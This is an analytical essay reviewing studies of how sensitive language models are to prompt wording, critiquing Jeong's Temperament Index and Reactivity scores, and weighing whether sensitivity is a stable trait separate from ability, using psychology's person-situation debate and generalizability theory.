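Jeong describes a model's behaviour as the joint product of a "Core" and a "Shell". The Core is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which Jeong compares to DNA. The Shell is everything else that affects how the model runs, and it has several layers:

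- The Hardware Shell includes the processor, the software that runs the model and the numerical precision of the weights.
- The Hard Shell consists of explicit instructions, such as a developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) or an assigned persona.
- The Soft Shell is the situation, including the conversation so far, the available tools and any stored memories.

An experiment in *M-CARE* shows why Jeong separates them. In a trust game, where each player chooses whether to cooperate, Claude Haiku cooperated about 95% of the time without special instructions and about 20% of the time when instructed to compete. The weights were the same in both cases, so the change must have come from the Hard Shell.

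Instructions had less effect in some other games. Jeong scored their influence in five games on a scale from 0 to 1, with the trust game highest at 0.75 and chess lowest at 0.10. One explanation is that an order to be aggressive leaves little choice in a game with only two possible moves, but could mean many things in chess. The scores are hard to interpret because Jeong rescaled them differently for each game. A change of 0.22 became 0.58 for Avalon and 0.35 for Codenames, while a change of 0.24 became 0.10 for chess. Without the rescaling, chess would rank above both. Jeong warns against comparing the sizes of the scores but considers the ranking robust.

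Agora-12 offers more direct evidence that models differ in how much their surroundings affect them. Jeong compared survival rates by model and by the language of the simulation. Survival clearly differed between models. Language had no clear effect overall (p = 0.235), but its effect depended on the model (p = 0.039). If language had the same effect on every model, a result at least this strong would occur about 4% of the time. This pattern would be expected if sensitivity varies between models, but the evidence is weak because it comes from four models in a single simulation.

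The Temperament Index measures the Core and Shell together, a combination that Jeong calls an agent. A score therefore describes a particular setup, not just the weights, and a different system prompt could change it. Jeong tested every model with only its default system prompt, and acknowledges that it's unknown how much a new Shell would change the results.

### What counts as Reactivity

In the Index, Reactivity is how much an agent's output changes when its environment changes but the task stays the same. Jeong has to distinguish it from two other traits, Compliance and Resilience.

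Compliance is how far a model goes along with an instruction or a user when doing so conflicts with its default behaviour. To avoid measuring compliance, the Reactivity test describes a setting, such as a boardroom, without assigning a role.

This rule excludes the result that led Jeong to the trait view. The agents received the "Citizen" and "Merchant" personas as instructions, so Mistral's response to them would now come under Compliance. In *Model Medicine*, Jeong still counted role assignment under Reactivity. The new boundary is clearer but imperfect, because mentioning a boardroom can also be an indirect way of asking for an answer that suits executives.

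Resilience is how well a model performs under stress, such as too much information, contradictory facts or a false claim in the question. Jeong classes neutral changes as Reactivity and stressful ones as Resilience. The framing test doesn't fit neatly into either, since "ten of a hundred patients die" is grimmer than "ninety of a hundred patients survive". Typos would also be difficult to place, because they make a question harder to read without making it threatening or contradictory.

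Jeong also checked whether the traits are separate. Among the nine instruction-tuned models, no correlation between two traits was larger than 0.42, and Jeong reported a correlation of 0.37 between Reactivity and Compliance. The published scores give −0.37, so Jeong probably reversed the Compliance scale in the analysis. With either sign, nine models are too few to show that the traits are independent. A sample correlation of −0.37 could plausibly reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.4. Jeong agrees that the correlations are rough estimates and need to be replicated.

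### How the test works

For the Reactivity test, Jeong wrote sets of prompts that ask for the same thing under different conditions. The conditions vary the phrasing, the setting, the framing as a gain or a loss, or whether an observer is present. The test then has three steps:

1. The model answers each prompt at temperature 0.
2. A program compares the answers to matching prompts in pairs. No version serves as the standard one, which avoids an arbitrary choice of baseline.
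3. The program averages the differences over all the pairs.

The program calculates two differences for each pair. One compares the keywords in the answers and the other compares their lengths:

keyword difference = 1 − (shared keywords ÷ all keywords)

length difference = |length of A − length of B| ÷ length of the longer answer

Suppose one answer has 200 words and the other has 130, and 18 of their 20 keywords appear in both. The keyword difference is 0.10 and the length difference is 0.35.

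The model also rates how similar its own answers are, from 1 (completely different) to 7 (identical). Jeong reverses this rating and converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. As a further check, Jeong also compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

A model with a Reactivity score below 0.20 counts as Anchored, one above 0.30 as Fluid, and one in between as Mixed. The labels for Reactivity and the other three traits form a four-letter code for each model. Jeong compares these codes to Myers-Briggs personality types and treats the numerical scores as the more precise version for researchers.

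The test doesn't include typos, new punctuation or shuffled answer options, which had some of the largest effects in other studies. A model could therefore be classified as Anchored and still lose many points on a benchmark because of a line break.

### The results

Jeong tested ten open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters from companies including Meta, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba. Nine were instruction-tuned and one was a base model. The table lists them by published Reactivity score, and its last column gives the average of the keyword and length differences.

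| Model | Parameters | Keyword difference | Length difference | Published Reactivity | Published label | Average of the two differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 0.067 | 0.114 | 0.11 | Anchored | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 0.107 | 0.158 | 0.16 | Anchored | 0.13 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 0.027 | 0.201 | 0.20 | Anchored | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 0.107 | 0.225 | 0.22 | Anchored | 0.17 |
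| SmolLM2 | 1.7B | 0.160 | 0.295 | 0.30 | Fluid | 0.23 |
| Mistral | 7B | 0.120 | 0.353 | 0.35 | Fluid | 0.24 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 7.8B | 0.107 | 0.385 | 0.39 | Fluid | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8B | 0.107 | 0.407 | 0.41 | Fluid | 0.26 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 0.147 | 0.444 | 0.44 | Fluid | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1, base model | 8B | 0.347 | 0.564 | 0.56 | Fluid | 0.46 |

Among the instruction-tuned models, Reactivity ranged from 0.11 for Gemma 3 to 0.44 for Phi-4-mini. Jeong concludes that models differ in temperament and that the differences don't follow model size.

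The base version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.56, compared with 0.16 for the instruction-tuned version. Jeong attributes the drop to instruction tuning, and thinks it makes the length and format of the answers more consistent, more than it does their content.

The comparison involves only one pair of models, and Jeong had to change the prompt format for the base model. A base model also hasn't learned when to end an answer, which could make the length of its answers erratic. That can't be the whole explanation, because the keyword difference was also three times as large. Still, Chatterjee and colleagues had mixed results when they compared base and instruction-tuned models, so the large drop for Llama 3.1 may not be typical. Jeong considers the finding provisional and wants to repeat the comparison with pairs from at least three or four model families.

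### What the published score measures

Jeong describes the Reactivity score in two ways. The main text names the model's own similarity rating as the primary measure, while the appendix defines the score as the average of the keyword and length differences. For all ten models, however, the published score equals the length difference alone, apart from rounding, so it fits neither description. Mistral, for example, has a keyword difference of 0.120 and a length difference of 0.353. Their average is 0.24, but its published score is 0.35.

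The labels depend on the choice of formula. With the average defined in the appendix, none of the instruction-tuned models would be Fluid. The five now labeled Fluid would become Mixed, although Phi-4-mini would narrowly miss the cut-off for Fluid.

Three of the published labels don't follow from the published cut-offs either. Gemma 2, Qwen3 and SmolLM2 all have length differences between 0.20 and 0.30, so they should be Mixed, but Jeong labels the first two Anchored and SmolLM2 Fluid. The SmolLM2 label matters because Jeong cites the identical codes of SmolLM2 and the much larger Mistral to argue that temperament doesn't depend on size.

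Jeong based the cut-offs on gaps between the scores of the same ten models, and acknowledges that this is circular. Jeong estimates that moving the cut-offs by 0.05 would change the labels of two or three models. The labels are therefore a convenient summary of this sample, and a new sample might need different ones.

The choice to measure length affects what the results mean more than the labels do. For Gemma 3, the shorter of two matching answers was on average 89% as long as the longer one. For Phi-4-mini it was 56%. These numbers don't show whether the advice changed. A model could recommend surgery in one answer and advise against it in another of the same length, and the measure would show no difference. Another model could appear highly reactive because it gave the same recommendation twice but added three examples the second time.

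The keyword difference comes closer to measuring content, but it is the same, 0.107, for Llama 3.1, which is Anchored, and EXAONE, which is Fluid. Two other models also have 0.107. To three decimal places, all ten keyword differences match multiples of 1/75, which suggests that the program looked for a small, fixed number of keywords. Mistral is only 1/75 above the four models with 0.107. The keyword measure is probably too coarse to rank most of the instruction-tuned models.

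Jeong presents Reactivity as a new interpretation of what *ProSA* and similar studies measure. However, the published Reactivity scores measure how much the length of an answer changes between prompts, while PSS measures how much its correctness or quality changes. A model that solves a problem under half of its prompts could have a high PSS but a low Reactivity score if its answers were all of similar length. A low Reactivity score therefore doesn't mean that a model would do well on *ProSA*.

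The self-ratings might have filled this gap, since a model could consider the content of its answers when comparing them. Jeong reports a correlation of 0.971 between the self-ratings and changes in accuracy, and argues that the ratings therefore reflect real behaviour. But the published profiles don't give either quantity for individual models, so readers can't check the correlation. Jeong also created the Index because models describe themselves unreliably, which is a reason to doubt their self-ratings too. Small models may also be poor judges of whether two long answers agree.

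All the other scoring uses fixed rules, with no human raters or LLM judge. This makes the results easy to reproduce, as Jeong points out. It also means nobody checked whether the rules capture what a reader would consider a different answer. Jeong lists a human check of some of the scores as a priority for future work.

### How the profiles compare with other behaviour

If Reactivity is a real disposition, it should help predict what a model does elsewhere. Jeong compared the profiles of four models with their behaviour in separate games and counted all four as matches. For example, Mistral cooperated in every round of the trust game, even when the other player exploited it. Jeong considers this consistent with its profile, presumably because Mistral also gave way to users in the Compliance test, changing its opinion on 70% of topics when they disagreed with it.

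EXAONE also cooperated in every round of the trust game, although it never changed its opinion in the Compliance test. Giving way to users therefore can't explain both models' cooperation. Their shared Fluid label doesn't explain it well either, because one would expect a Fluid model to respond to the other player's behaviour. The Anchored models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, cooperated in 71% and 65% of rounds, so the Fluid models behaved more uniformly in this game.

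Jeong chose the descriptions of the games after seeing the profiles, and acknowledges that the comparison is not a quantitative prediction. Jeong nevertheless concludes that the profiles predict behaviour. A proper test would involve predicting what a Fluid model will do in a particular game and then checking whether it does.

The results also differ from those of Agora-12, where Jeong described EXAONE as minimally sensitive to its environment and Mistral as the most sensitive of the four models. In the Temperament Index, EXAONE scores higher than Mistral, 0.39 to 0.35. The difference is small, and the Agora-12 simulation tested other kinds of change, including assigned personas, but its results would not have correctly predicted the order of the two models in the Index.

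### What remains untested

Jeong acknowledges many of the limits of the Index. The models tested were all small and open, so it's unknown whether the results apply to the much larger commercial models that most people use. Jeong plans to test large models, and to run several models under several Shells to measure how much of a score comes from the weights and how much from the setup. Jeong also plans to develop a shorter version of the test and to repeat the measurements when developers update a model.

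The Index was meant to establish what is normal, but a sample of ten small models can't show whether 0.44 is unusually high for a language model. It can only show how those models compare with one another, for example that Phi-4-mini varied more than Gemma 3. Jeong made the same criticism of Agora-12, which also compared models without a normal range.

The Index appears to have no later version and no replication by another research group, and the same is true of much of the work around it. A single group documented all 20 cases in *M-CARE*, and no independent group has repeated any of the experiments. Jeong describes independent replication as essential.

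### Whether neither pole is better

The claim that Fluid and Anchored models are equally good is most convincing for changes of form, such as a more casual answer to a casual question, because these don't misinform anyone. The published Reactivity scores measure changes in length, so they mostly reflect this harmless kind of variation.

Changes in content are harder to stay neutral about. Jeong defines Reactivity as variation that occurs while the task stays the same. If the task is the same, a correct answer to one prompt is also correct for the other, so a model gains nothing by changing it. Adapting the content is useful mainly when the new setting affects the answer, but then the task has arguably changed too. The examples that make a Fluid model look attractive therefore tend to fall outside Jeong's definition.

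Jeong could reply that the same task can have different good answers in different settings. Advice on keeping staff might reasonably mention shift patterns in a hospital and bonuses in a boardroom. This is a fair defence of some of the test prompts, but the Index adds up all the differences, whether they made the answer better or worse, so the same score can reflect sensible adjustments or careless ones.

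Jeong had already noticed this problem in *Model Medicine*. One model kept the same prediction in all 30 trials of a stress test, and Jeong at first took this for robustness. But keeping an answer is a strength only when the answer ought to stay the same. If new information calls for a different one, it is rigidity. Jeong therefore proposed to split Reactivity into two scores, one for keeping answers that should stay the same and one for updating answers that should change. This gives four types:

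| | Updates answers when it should | Fails to update answers when it should |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps answers when it should** | Adaptive | Rigid |
| **Changes answers when it shouldn't** | Volatile | Erratic |

These types are no longer neutral. Some jobs might suit a Rigid model and others a Volatile one, but it's hard to think of a job for which a developer would choose an Erratic model over an Adaptive one. The April 2026 version of the Index still uses a single Reactivity score, and Adaptive and Erratic models could receive the same score because both change some of their answers.

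## Is a model's sensitivity stable enough to be a trait?

A trait has to last. If Phi-4-mini is more sensitive than Gemma 3 in one test, it should usually be more sensitive in other tests too. The amount can change, because some tests unsettle every model, but the order of the models should stay roughly the same. A claim that sensitivity is a trait therefore requires four things:

- Models keep their order across tasks. A model that is steadier than others on science questions is also steadier on programming problems.
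- They keep it across kinds of perturbation, so a model that copes well with typos also copes well with shuffled options.
- They keep it across measures, such as PSS, entropy and POSIX.
- They keep it when a researcher repeats the test with new questions and new paraphrases. Under greedy decoding, the same prompts should give the same answers, so running them again shows almost nothing.

Jeong tested each model in only one configuration, so the Index can't show whether the models would rank in the same order in other configurations. Jeong chose the word "temperament" partly because training fixes a model's tendencies. Fixed weights make a model repeatable, but they don't guarantee that a model sensitive on one task will be sensitive on another.

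A stable order also would not show what the scores measure, because models might keep the same order due to some other lasting difference between them, such as ability. Lin cites a stricter requirement from Borsboom and colleagues (2004), that the attribute must exist in the system and that changes in it must cause changes in the score.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for this kind of causal evidence for human personality traits in the internal features of an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One feature was active in 347 of 500 descriptions of conscientious behaviour but only 31 of 500 descriptions of the opposite, and the gap remained after heavy paraphrasing. When they strengthened or weakened such features, the model's choices shifted in a separate set of situations. In a similar experiment on sensitivity, researchers would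 look for a feature that makes a model more or less steady across wordings.

### The person-situation debate

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed research on whether people behave consistently. Children who cheated in one situation, for example, were only slightly more likely than others to lie or steal in another. Correlations between behavior in different situations rarely exceeded about 0.30. Mischel concluded that broad traits such as honesty are poor predictors of what someone will do in a particular situation.

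One reply was that a single observation is a poor measure of a person. Seymour Epstein (1979) had people record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. One day's record correlated weakly with another's, but averages over many days correlated strongly with each other.

Mischel later developed a different reply with Yuichi Shoda. In the 1990s, they and Jack Wright published observations of children at a summer camp. Some children became aggressive when an adult warned them but not when another child teased them, and others did the opposite. Each child's pattern tended to repeat. On this view, a trait can be a stable rule like "if this situation, then this behaviour", even if the behaviour varies a lot.

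The same trait can also produce different actions, an argument that Zhang and colleagues trace to Gordon Allport in 1937. An agreeable person may comfort a friend in one situation and accept a compromise in another. Likewise, a sensitive model might switch options on a multiple-choice test and write a worse answer to an open-ended request. Sensitivity scores for the two tasks have different scales, but a researcher can still check whether the same models rank high on both.

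An if-then pattern could explain some of the uneven results for language models. In the *ProSA* tests, for example, Qwen1.5-14B was robust on CommonsenseQA but was the most sensitive model on MATH. If it were also unusually sensitive on other mathematics tests, that would be a stable fact about the model. But this would support a weaker claim than Jeong's, because a single Reactivity score can't express the pattern. Any uneven set of results can also be described as an if-then pattern afterwards, so the pattern counts as a trait only if it appears again in new data.

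### How much of the variation belongs to the model

Generalizability theory can quantify these claims. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 to measure how much a test score depends on the person taking the test and how much on the particular questions, examiners or occasions. Researchers now apply it to language models. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, uses it to help auditors decide whether to add more repeats or more models.

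To test whether sensitivity is a trait, a researcher would apply the method to sensitivity scores instead of answers. Suppose the researcher measures PSS for many models on several tasks, with several kinds of perturbation. Each score is then a sum of five parts:

sensitivity = average for the task and perturbation + model + model-by-task + model-by-perturbation + residual

The average is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect their order. The model part is how far a model's overall sensitivity is above or below that of the others. The model-by-task part is its extra sensitivity on a particular task, and the model-by-perturbation part is its extra sensitivity to a particular kind of change. The residual contains everything else, including luck in the choice of questions and effects specific to one combination of model, task and kind of change.

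The researcher estimates how much each part varies. If M, MT, MP and R are the variances of the last four parts, and the researcher averages each model's scores over t tasks and p kinds of perturbation, then the share that belongs to the model is

share = M ÷ (M + MT/t + MP/p + R/(t × p))

The share ranges from 0, when none of the differences between the averages come from the models, to 1, when all of them do. It is also roughly the correlation to expect between the results of two researchers who independently choose their tasks and perturbations from the same range.

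With the invented values M = 4, MT = 6, MP = 2 and R = 8, one task and one kind of perturbation give a share of 4 ÷ (4 + 6 + 2 + 8) = 0.20. Four of each give 4 ÷ (4 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.62. The next table compares ways of spending the same effort.

| Tasks | Kinds of perturbation | Combinations to test | Share that belongs to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 0.38 |
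| 16 | 1 | 16 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.62 |

In this example, testing sixteen kinds of perturbation on one task is a poor choice, because you can't tell whether the result is peculiar to that task. Test designers often want a reliability of at least 0.8, which would take nine tasks and nine kinds of perturbation.

Even a fairly reliable average may predict little about a particular case. With the same invented values, a model's average sensitivity over four tasks and four kinds of perturbation would correlate at only 0.35 with its sensitivity on one new task under one new kind of perturbation. Epstein's view, supported by the 0.62, and Mischel's, supported by the 0.35, would therefore both be right about the same models.

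On the if-then view, the predictable share also includes the two interaction parts, because a researcher who knows how a model behaves on a certain kind of task, and under a certain kind of perturbation, can use them to predict its scores. In the example, the three parts make up (4 + 6 + 2) ÷ 20 = 0.60 of the variation in single scores, so someone with a detailed profile could predict most of it.

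The calculation assumes that the prompts are interchangeable samples. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompt variants as interchangeable only if they share the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. Adding prompts doesn't average out the effect of a scoring method they all share. If a researcher scores every task by option probabilities, the models might keep their order because the same scoring error affects them on every task.

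### Unstable answers and unstable sensitivity

Several studies have found that language models give unstable answers to personality questionnaires, but a model's sensitivity to wording could still be stable enough to be a trait. Suppose Model A's extraversion score stays between 2.9 and 3.1 across different wordings, while Model B's ranges from 2 to 4. Model B has no dependable level of extraversion, but if its scores also vary more than Model A's on every other questionnaire and benchmark, it is dependably the more sensitive model.

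An unstable personality score is therefore evidence against personality traits, but it doesn't count against sensitivity being a trait. To do that, a study would have to show that the ranking of models by instability changes.

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) is one of the largest studies of this kind. The researchers tested more than 20 open models, ranging from 1 billion to over 600 billion parameters, on two standard questionnaires and on versions rewritten to suit a language model. For example, "Is talkative" became "I generate lengthy, detailed responses". They used 250 question orders and 100 sets of paraphrases.

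According to the August 2025 version, reordering the questions shifted scores by an average of 20% of the scale. Even models with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.4 on a five-point scale. The rewritten questionnaires produced more variation than the originals, so irrelevant questions about human life weren't the cause. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architecture needed for consistent behaviour.

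Some of the results fit the idea that sensitivity is a trait. Larger models varied less, so the models differed systematically in how unstable they were. Other results show that the differences between models depend on how the questions are changed. Paraphrasing the questions caused less variation than reordering them in models below 50 billion parameters, but more in larger models.

This reversal doesn't necessarily change how the models rank by sensitivity. If a small model's standard deviation were 0.9 with reordering and 0.7 with paraphrasing, and a large model's were 0.4 and 0.5, the small model would be more sensitive both times. The group of larger models also had only four members. The reported significance comes from comparing 284 question results, so it is weak evidence of how other large models would behave.

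Consistency also depended on the setup. Keeping earlier questions in the conversation made small models much less consistent and large ones more consistent. A Buddhist persona reduced variation across model sizes, while a persona with schizophrenia increased it.

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of wording with the effect that a personality test is supposed to measure. They asked 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to answer questionnaires as one of five people. They wrote five equivalent versions of each of four parts of the prompt: the description of the person, the instruction, the question and the answer labels. Combining the versions gave 625 prompts for each pairing of person and question.

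For each prompt, they recorded the probabilities of the five possible answers. To compare two prompts, they measured how far probability had to move along the scale to turn one set of probabilities into the other. Moving all of it by one step, say from "agree" to "strongly agree", counts as a distance of 1. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning shifted the answers by average distances of 0.5 to 1.

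Schwager and colleagues next split the variation in the answers into a part due to the person described and a part due to wording and labels. In the smallest models, the person had practically no effect. The effect grew with model size, but even at 14 billion parameters, wording and labels accounted for more than half of the explained variation on many questions. The answers are therefore weak evidence about the personality the models are supposed to imitate.

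The same study offers mixed evidence on whether sensitivity is a trait. Changing the instruction or answer labels usually had more effect than paraphrasing. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction, and Llama models to the labels. Qwen3-14B was unusually sensitive to reworded questions, but smaller Qwen models weren't. Llama and Qwen models became steadier with size, while Ministral and Gemma models became less steady.

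Schwager and colleagues conclude that there is "no unified pattern of robustness" within model families, so it is risky to predict one model's sensitivity from that of another in the same family. Sensitivity could still be a stable trait of each individual model, even if it differs across the family.

Low sensitivity may not mean that a model is steady. In the same study, Llama-3.2-1B hardly reacted to some prompt changes, apparently because it didn't process the prompt's meaning at all.

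*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) varied the situation instead of the wording. It gave four models a personality questionnaire, first in neutral conditions and then after describing one of six locations, such as a bar or a workplace, or one of six life events, such as divorce. The neutral results were stable over five trials, but the scores changed when the situation did.

Yu and colleagues report the average shift in each model's personality scores for each of the six locations. The order of sensitivity was the same in all six. GPT-4o-mini shifted least, by 0.016 to 0.021, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b.

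We would expect this from a trait, but it isn't strong evidence for one. Yu and colleagues don't test the order, and they describe Gemini's responses as the strongest, which doesn't match the shifts they report. All six results use the same questionnaire and neutral starting scores, so an error in a starting score would affect every location. If the averages include both positive and negative shifts, a rise in one personality trait could cancel a fall in another. The prompts told models to take the setting into account, so some of the change probably came from following that instruction.

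The study also included two agents, AutoGen and CAMEL, which are programs that run a language model with extra instructions and steps. Both used GPT-4o-mini, the steadiest model in the location tests. On its own, GPT-4o-mini typically lost about 2 points on conscientiousness (maximum 60) in the settings where its score fell. In CAMEL it generally lost 4 to 6, and in AutoGen it lost nearly 20 in several locations. The weights were the same in all three cases, so if sensitivity is a trait here, it belongs to the whole agent, which is how Jeong defines it.

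### Whether models keep their order across tasks and perturbations

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested this question more directly. They used models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen), three sets of factual questions and three sets of questions about opinions or values. They made seven kinds of change to each question and measured consistency:

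consistency = number of variants with the most common answer ÷ number of variants

Average consistency was 0.85 for factual questions and 0.79 for opinion questions. It varied more with the kind of change made to the prompt. It was above 0.91 for paraphrases, spelling mistakes, synonyms and logically equivalent instructions, about 0.80 for new labels and formats, and only 0.41 when the options were reordered.

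The figure for option order needs some caution. Kamal and colleagues say they tracked the correct answer through the shuffling where one existed, but they don't explain how they matched the shuffled options for opinion questions, which have no correct answer. If they compared option letters instead of content, a model that always chose the same opinion would have looked inconsistent.

They found that the effect of each kind of change depended on the model, and concluded that robustness "is not a single model trait". But a statistically significant interaction doesn't rule out a trait. In the invented example, a model's sensitivity varies with the task and the kind of change, yet its average over four tasks and four kinds of change is still fairly stable. Whether sensitivity is stable enough to be a trait depends on how large the interactions are compared with the overall differences between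 models, which significance tests don't measure.

A table in their appendix gives some idea of whether the order holds across tasks. It lists a test statistic for each model and set of questions, and a higher number means that the kind of change made a clearer difference to how consistent the model was.

| Questions | Gemma | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (factual) | 192 | 281 | 504 | 1,007 |
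| MMLU (factual) | 97 | 333 | 315 | 221 |
| CulturalBench (factual) | 280 | 331 | 450 | 408 |
| Political Compass Test (opinion) | 757 | 1,367 | 1,277 | 173 |
| ValueBench (opinion) | 994 | 1,766 | 1,659 | 503 |
| World Values Survey (opinion) | 1,147 | 1,633 | 2,245 | 588 |

Qwen has the highest number on ARC but the lowest on all three sets of opinion questions. The rank correlation averages 0.87 between two opinion sets, 0.47 between two factual sets, and only 0.18 between a factual set and an opinion set. This looks like an if-then pattern, in which models keep their order within a type of question but not between types. The evidence is thin because it covers only four models. The statistic also doesn't measure sensitivity directly, since a model that reacted equally badly to every kind of change would get a low number.

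The *Brittlebench* results allow a similar check across kinds of perturbation. Romanou and colleagues measured how much accuracy eight models lost through word-level changes, padding, additions and paraphrases. The rank correlation is 0.35 between the losses from word-level changes and padding, and −0.50 between those from padding and paraphrases. The average over all six pairs is 0.03, so knowing which models lost the most accuracy from one kind of change would hardly have helped predict which lost the most from another.

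This is partly because most losses from paraphrases were close to zero, so tiny differences decided the order. Without paraphrases, the average correlation is 0.26.

*Order Matters* (2025) tested 15 models with different solved examples in the prompt, and with the same examples in a different order. The models' sensitivities to these two changes agreed much more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. However, both sensitivities come from the same grid of test results, with order varying in one direction and choice of examples in the other. A model with erratic results would score high on both, which raises the correlation. The two changes are also closely related, unlike typos and paraphrases.

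The closest thing to a direct comparison between tasks is *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten frontier models as agents on two sets of long tasks. APEX-Agents contains professional work from banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon contains tasks that use several software tools. The study removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced errors in one of four places, such as the user's request or the description of a tool, and measured how much of its original score each model lost.

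Kimi-K3 had the smallest loss on APEX-Agents (2.5%) but the sixth smallest on Toolathlon (28.1%). Claude Opus 5 had the sixth smallest on APEX-Agents (15.8%) and the smallest on Toolathlon (11.6%). Across all ten models, the rank correlation between losses on the two benchmarks is 0.05. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should measure robustness in the environment where they will use a model.

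This result is evidence against robustness being a general trait, but ten models are too few to settle the question. The result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.65. Each benchmark also had only 25 tasks, so the measured losses are noisy. Qwen3.8-Max originally scored 12% on Toolathlon, the equivalent of three tasks, and lost 41% of that score. If it had originally solved one task fewer, its loss would have been 11%. Noise this large pushes the measured correlation towards zero even if the models differ in a stable way.

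*AgentPerturb* also tests more than prompt sensitivity as other researchers define it. Its changes kept the goal the same and the task solvable, but they sometimes required the model to ask for missing facts or notice a false statement. A model might do both well and still be sensitive to punctuation.

Even when the task and its wording change very little, a few combinations of model and task can be unusually sensitive to the prompt. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) covers models that produce embeddings for uses such as search. The standard deviation across prompts was typically 2–6% of a model's average score, but for the BGE models it reached 30–45% on individual tasks, which a single overall score would hide.

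### Different measures and repeated tests

Researchers have done less to check whether different measures rank models the same way. Jeong reports a correlation of 0.57 between the keyword and length differences of the nine instruction-tuned models, and treats the two differences as separate aspects of Reactivity. With nine models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.90. Even if 0.57 is right, a model's rank depends noticeably on which difference the tester uses.

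*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) makes a narrower check, comparing how its sensitivity measure ranks models at 16 values of a threshold that the researcher has to choose. Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.95, which means that about 97% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. The choice of threshold therefore has little effect on the ranking. But the check covers only one measure, so it doesn't show that the ranking would agree with one based on PSS or POSIX.

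Evidence from repeated tests is also scarce. The stable neutral scores in *PTCBENCH* show that the models' personality scores were repeatable, but not that their reactions to a new setting were. Jeong's planned tests of updated models won't settle this either, because an update changes the weights. To find out whether the measurement itself is reliable, Jeong would have to test the same version with a new set of prompts.

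### What a direct test would need

No study appears to have measured how much of prompt sensitivity is due to the model itself, using prompts with the same meaning across several tasks and kinds of perturbation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports a comparable test for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. It ranks models by how susceptible they are after training on each of 13 datasets. The average rank correlation between datasets was 0.80, although the lowest was 0.33, and leaving out any one dataset hardly changed the overall ranking.

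A test of prompt sensitivity could follow the same plan, but it would need more models than most of these studies used. Even with 50 models, a correlation of 0.5 between sensitivity on two tasks would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.68. The test would also need several sets of questions for each type of task to distinguish a stable if-then pattern from luck.

A small version wouldn't require any new answers from models. Schwager and colleagues already have sensitivity results for 13 models, four parts of the prompt and two questionnaires. They used their method to split up the variation in the models' answers, but could also apply it to the sensitivity scores.

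## Is sensitivity separate from ability?

A student who hasn't studied chemistry may change an answer when the teacher rewords the question. The student is guessing, so a separate score for sensitivity to wording would add little to the exam mark. Similarly, if language models change their answers only when they are unsure or bad at a task, their sensitivity isn't a separate trait.

Sensitivity is separate from ability only if two models with the same accuracy and the same confidence in their answers can differ in how often rewording changes those answers. Whether they do depends partly on why rewording changes answers.

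### Close calls between two answers

Under greedy decoding, rewording changes an answer when it moves the probabilities by more than the gap between the top two options. If the only options are "yes" and "no", a convenient measure of the gap is

lead = ln(probability of "yes" ÷ probability of "no")

Suppose that a rewording lowers the lead by 0.3 on each of two questions:

| "Yes" before | Lead before | Lead after | "Yes" after | Answer |
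|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | −0.22 | 45% | Changes to "no" |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.64 | 93% | Stays "yes" |

The rewording has the same effect on both questions, but only the near-tie question's answer changes. This may explain much of the link that Zhuo and colleagues found between low confidence and high PSS. However, they compared questions within each model and warn that confidence levels aren't comparable between models, so the result can't show that a more sensitive model is simply a less confident one.

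Two models can have the same lead and still differ in sensitivity. Suppose Models P and Q both have a lead of 1, so each gives "yes" a probability of 73%. Rewording the prompt typically moves the lead by 0.3 in Model P and by 1 in Model Q. If these movements follow a normal distribution, fewer than one rewording in a thousand will flip Model P's answer, but about 16% will flip Model Q's. The size of the movements is the part of sensitivity that could be separate from uncertainty, but PSS and flip rates combine it with the size of the lead.

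A model can also be sure of its answer under every wording and still change it. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% under one wording and 10% under another. A second model gives it 50% under both. Averaged over the wordings, both models are at 50%, but for different reasons. Entropy, the measure of spread introduced earlier, can separate them:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within a wording + disagreement between wordings

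The total is 0.69 for the model that switches, and 53% of it comes from disagreement between wordings, compared with none for the model that stays at 50%.

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) refines this calculation to also account for how close the answers are in meaning. The paper treats prompt sensitivity as a failure to generalize from one wording to another. Averaging a model's answers over paraphrases improved its calibration (how well its confidence matches its chance of being right) without reducing accuracy. This suggests that testing a single wording misses some of a model's uncertainty.

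The confidence measure in *ProSA* wouldn't detect this kind of uncertainty because it doesn't check whether the top answer is the same under each prompt. The model that switches would count as 90% confident. The link between confidence and PSS shows that such cases are less common than near-ties, but it doesn't rule them out.

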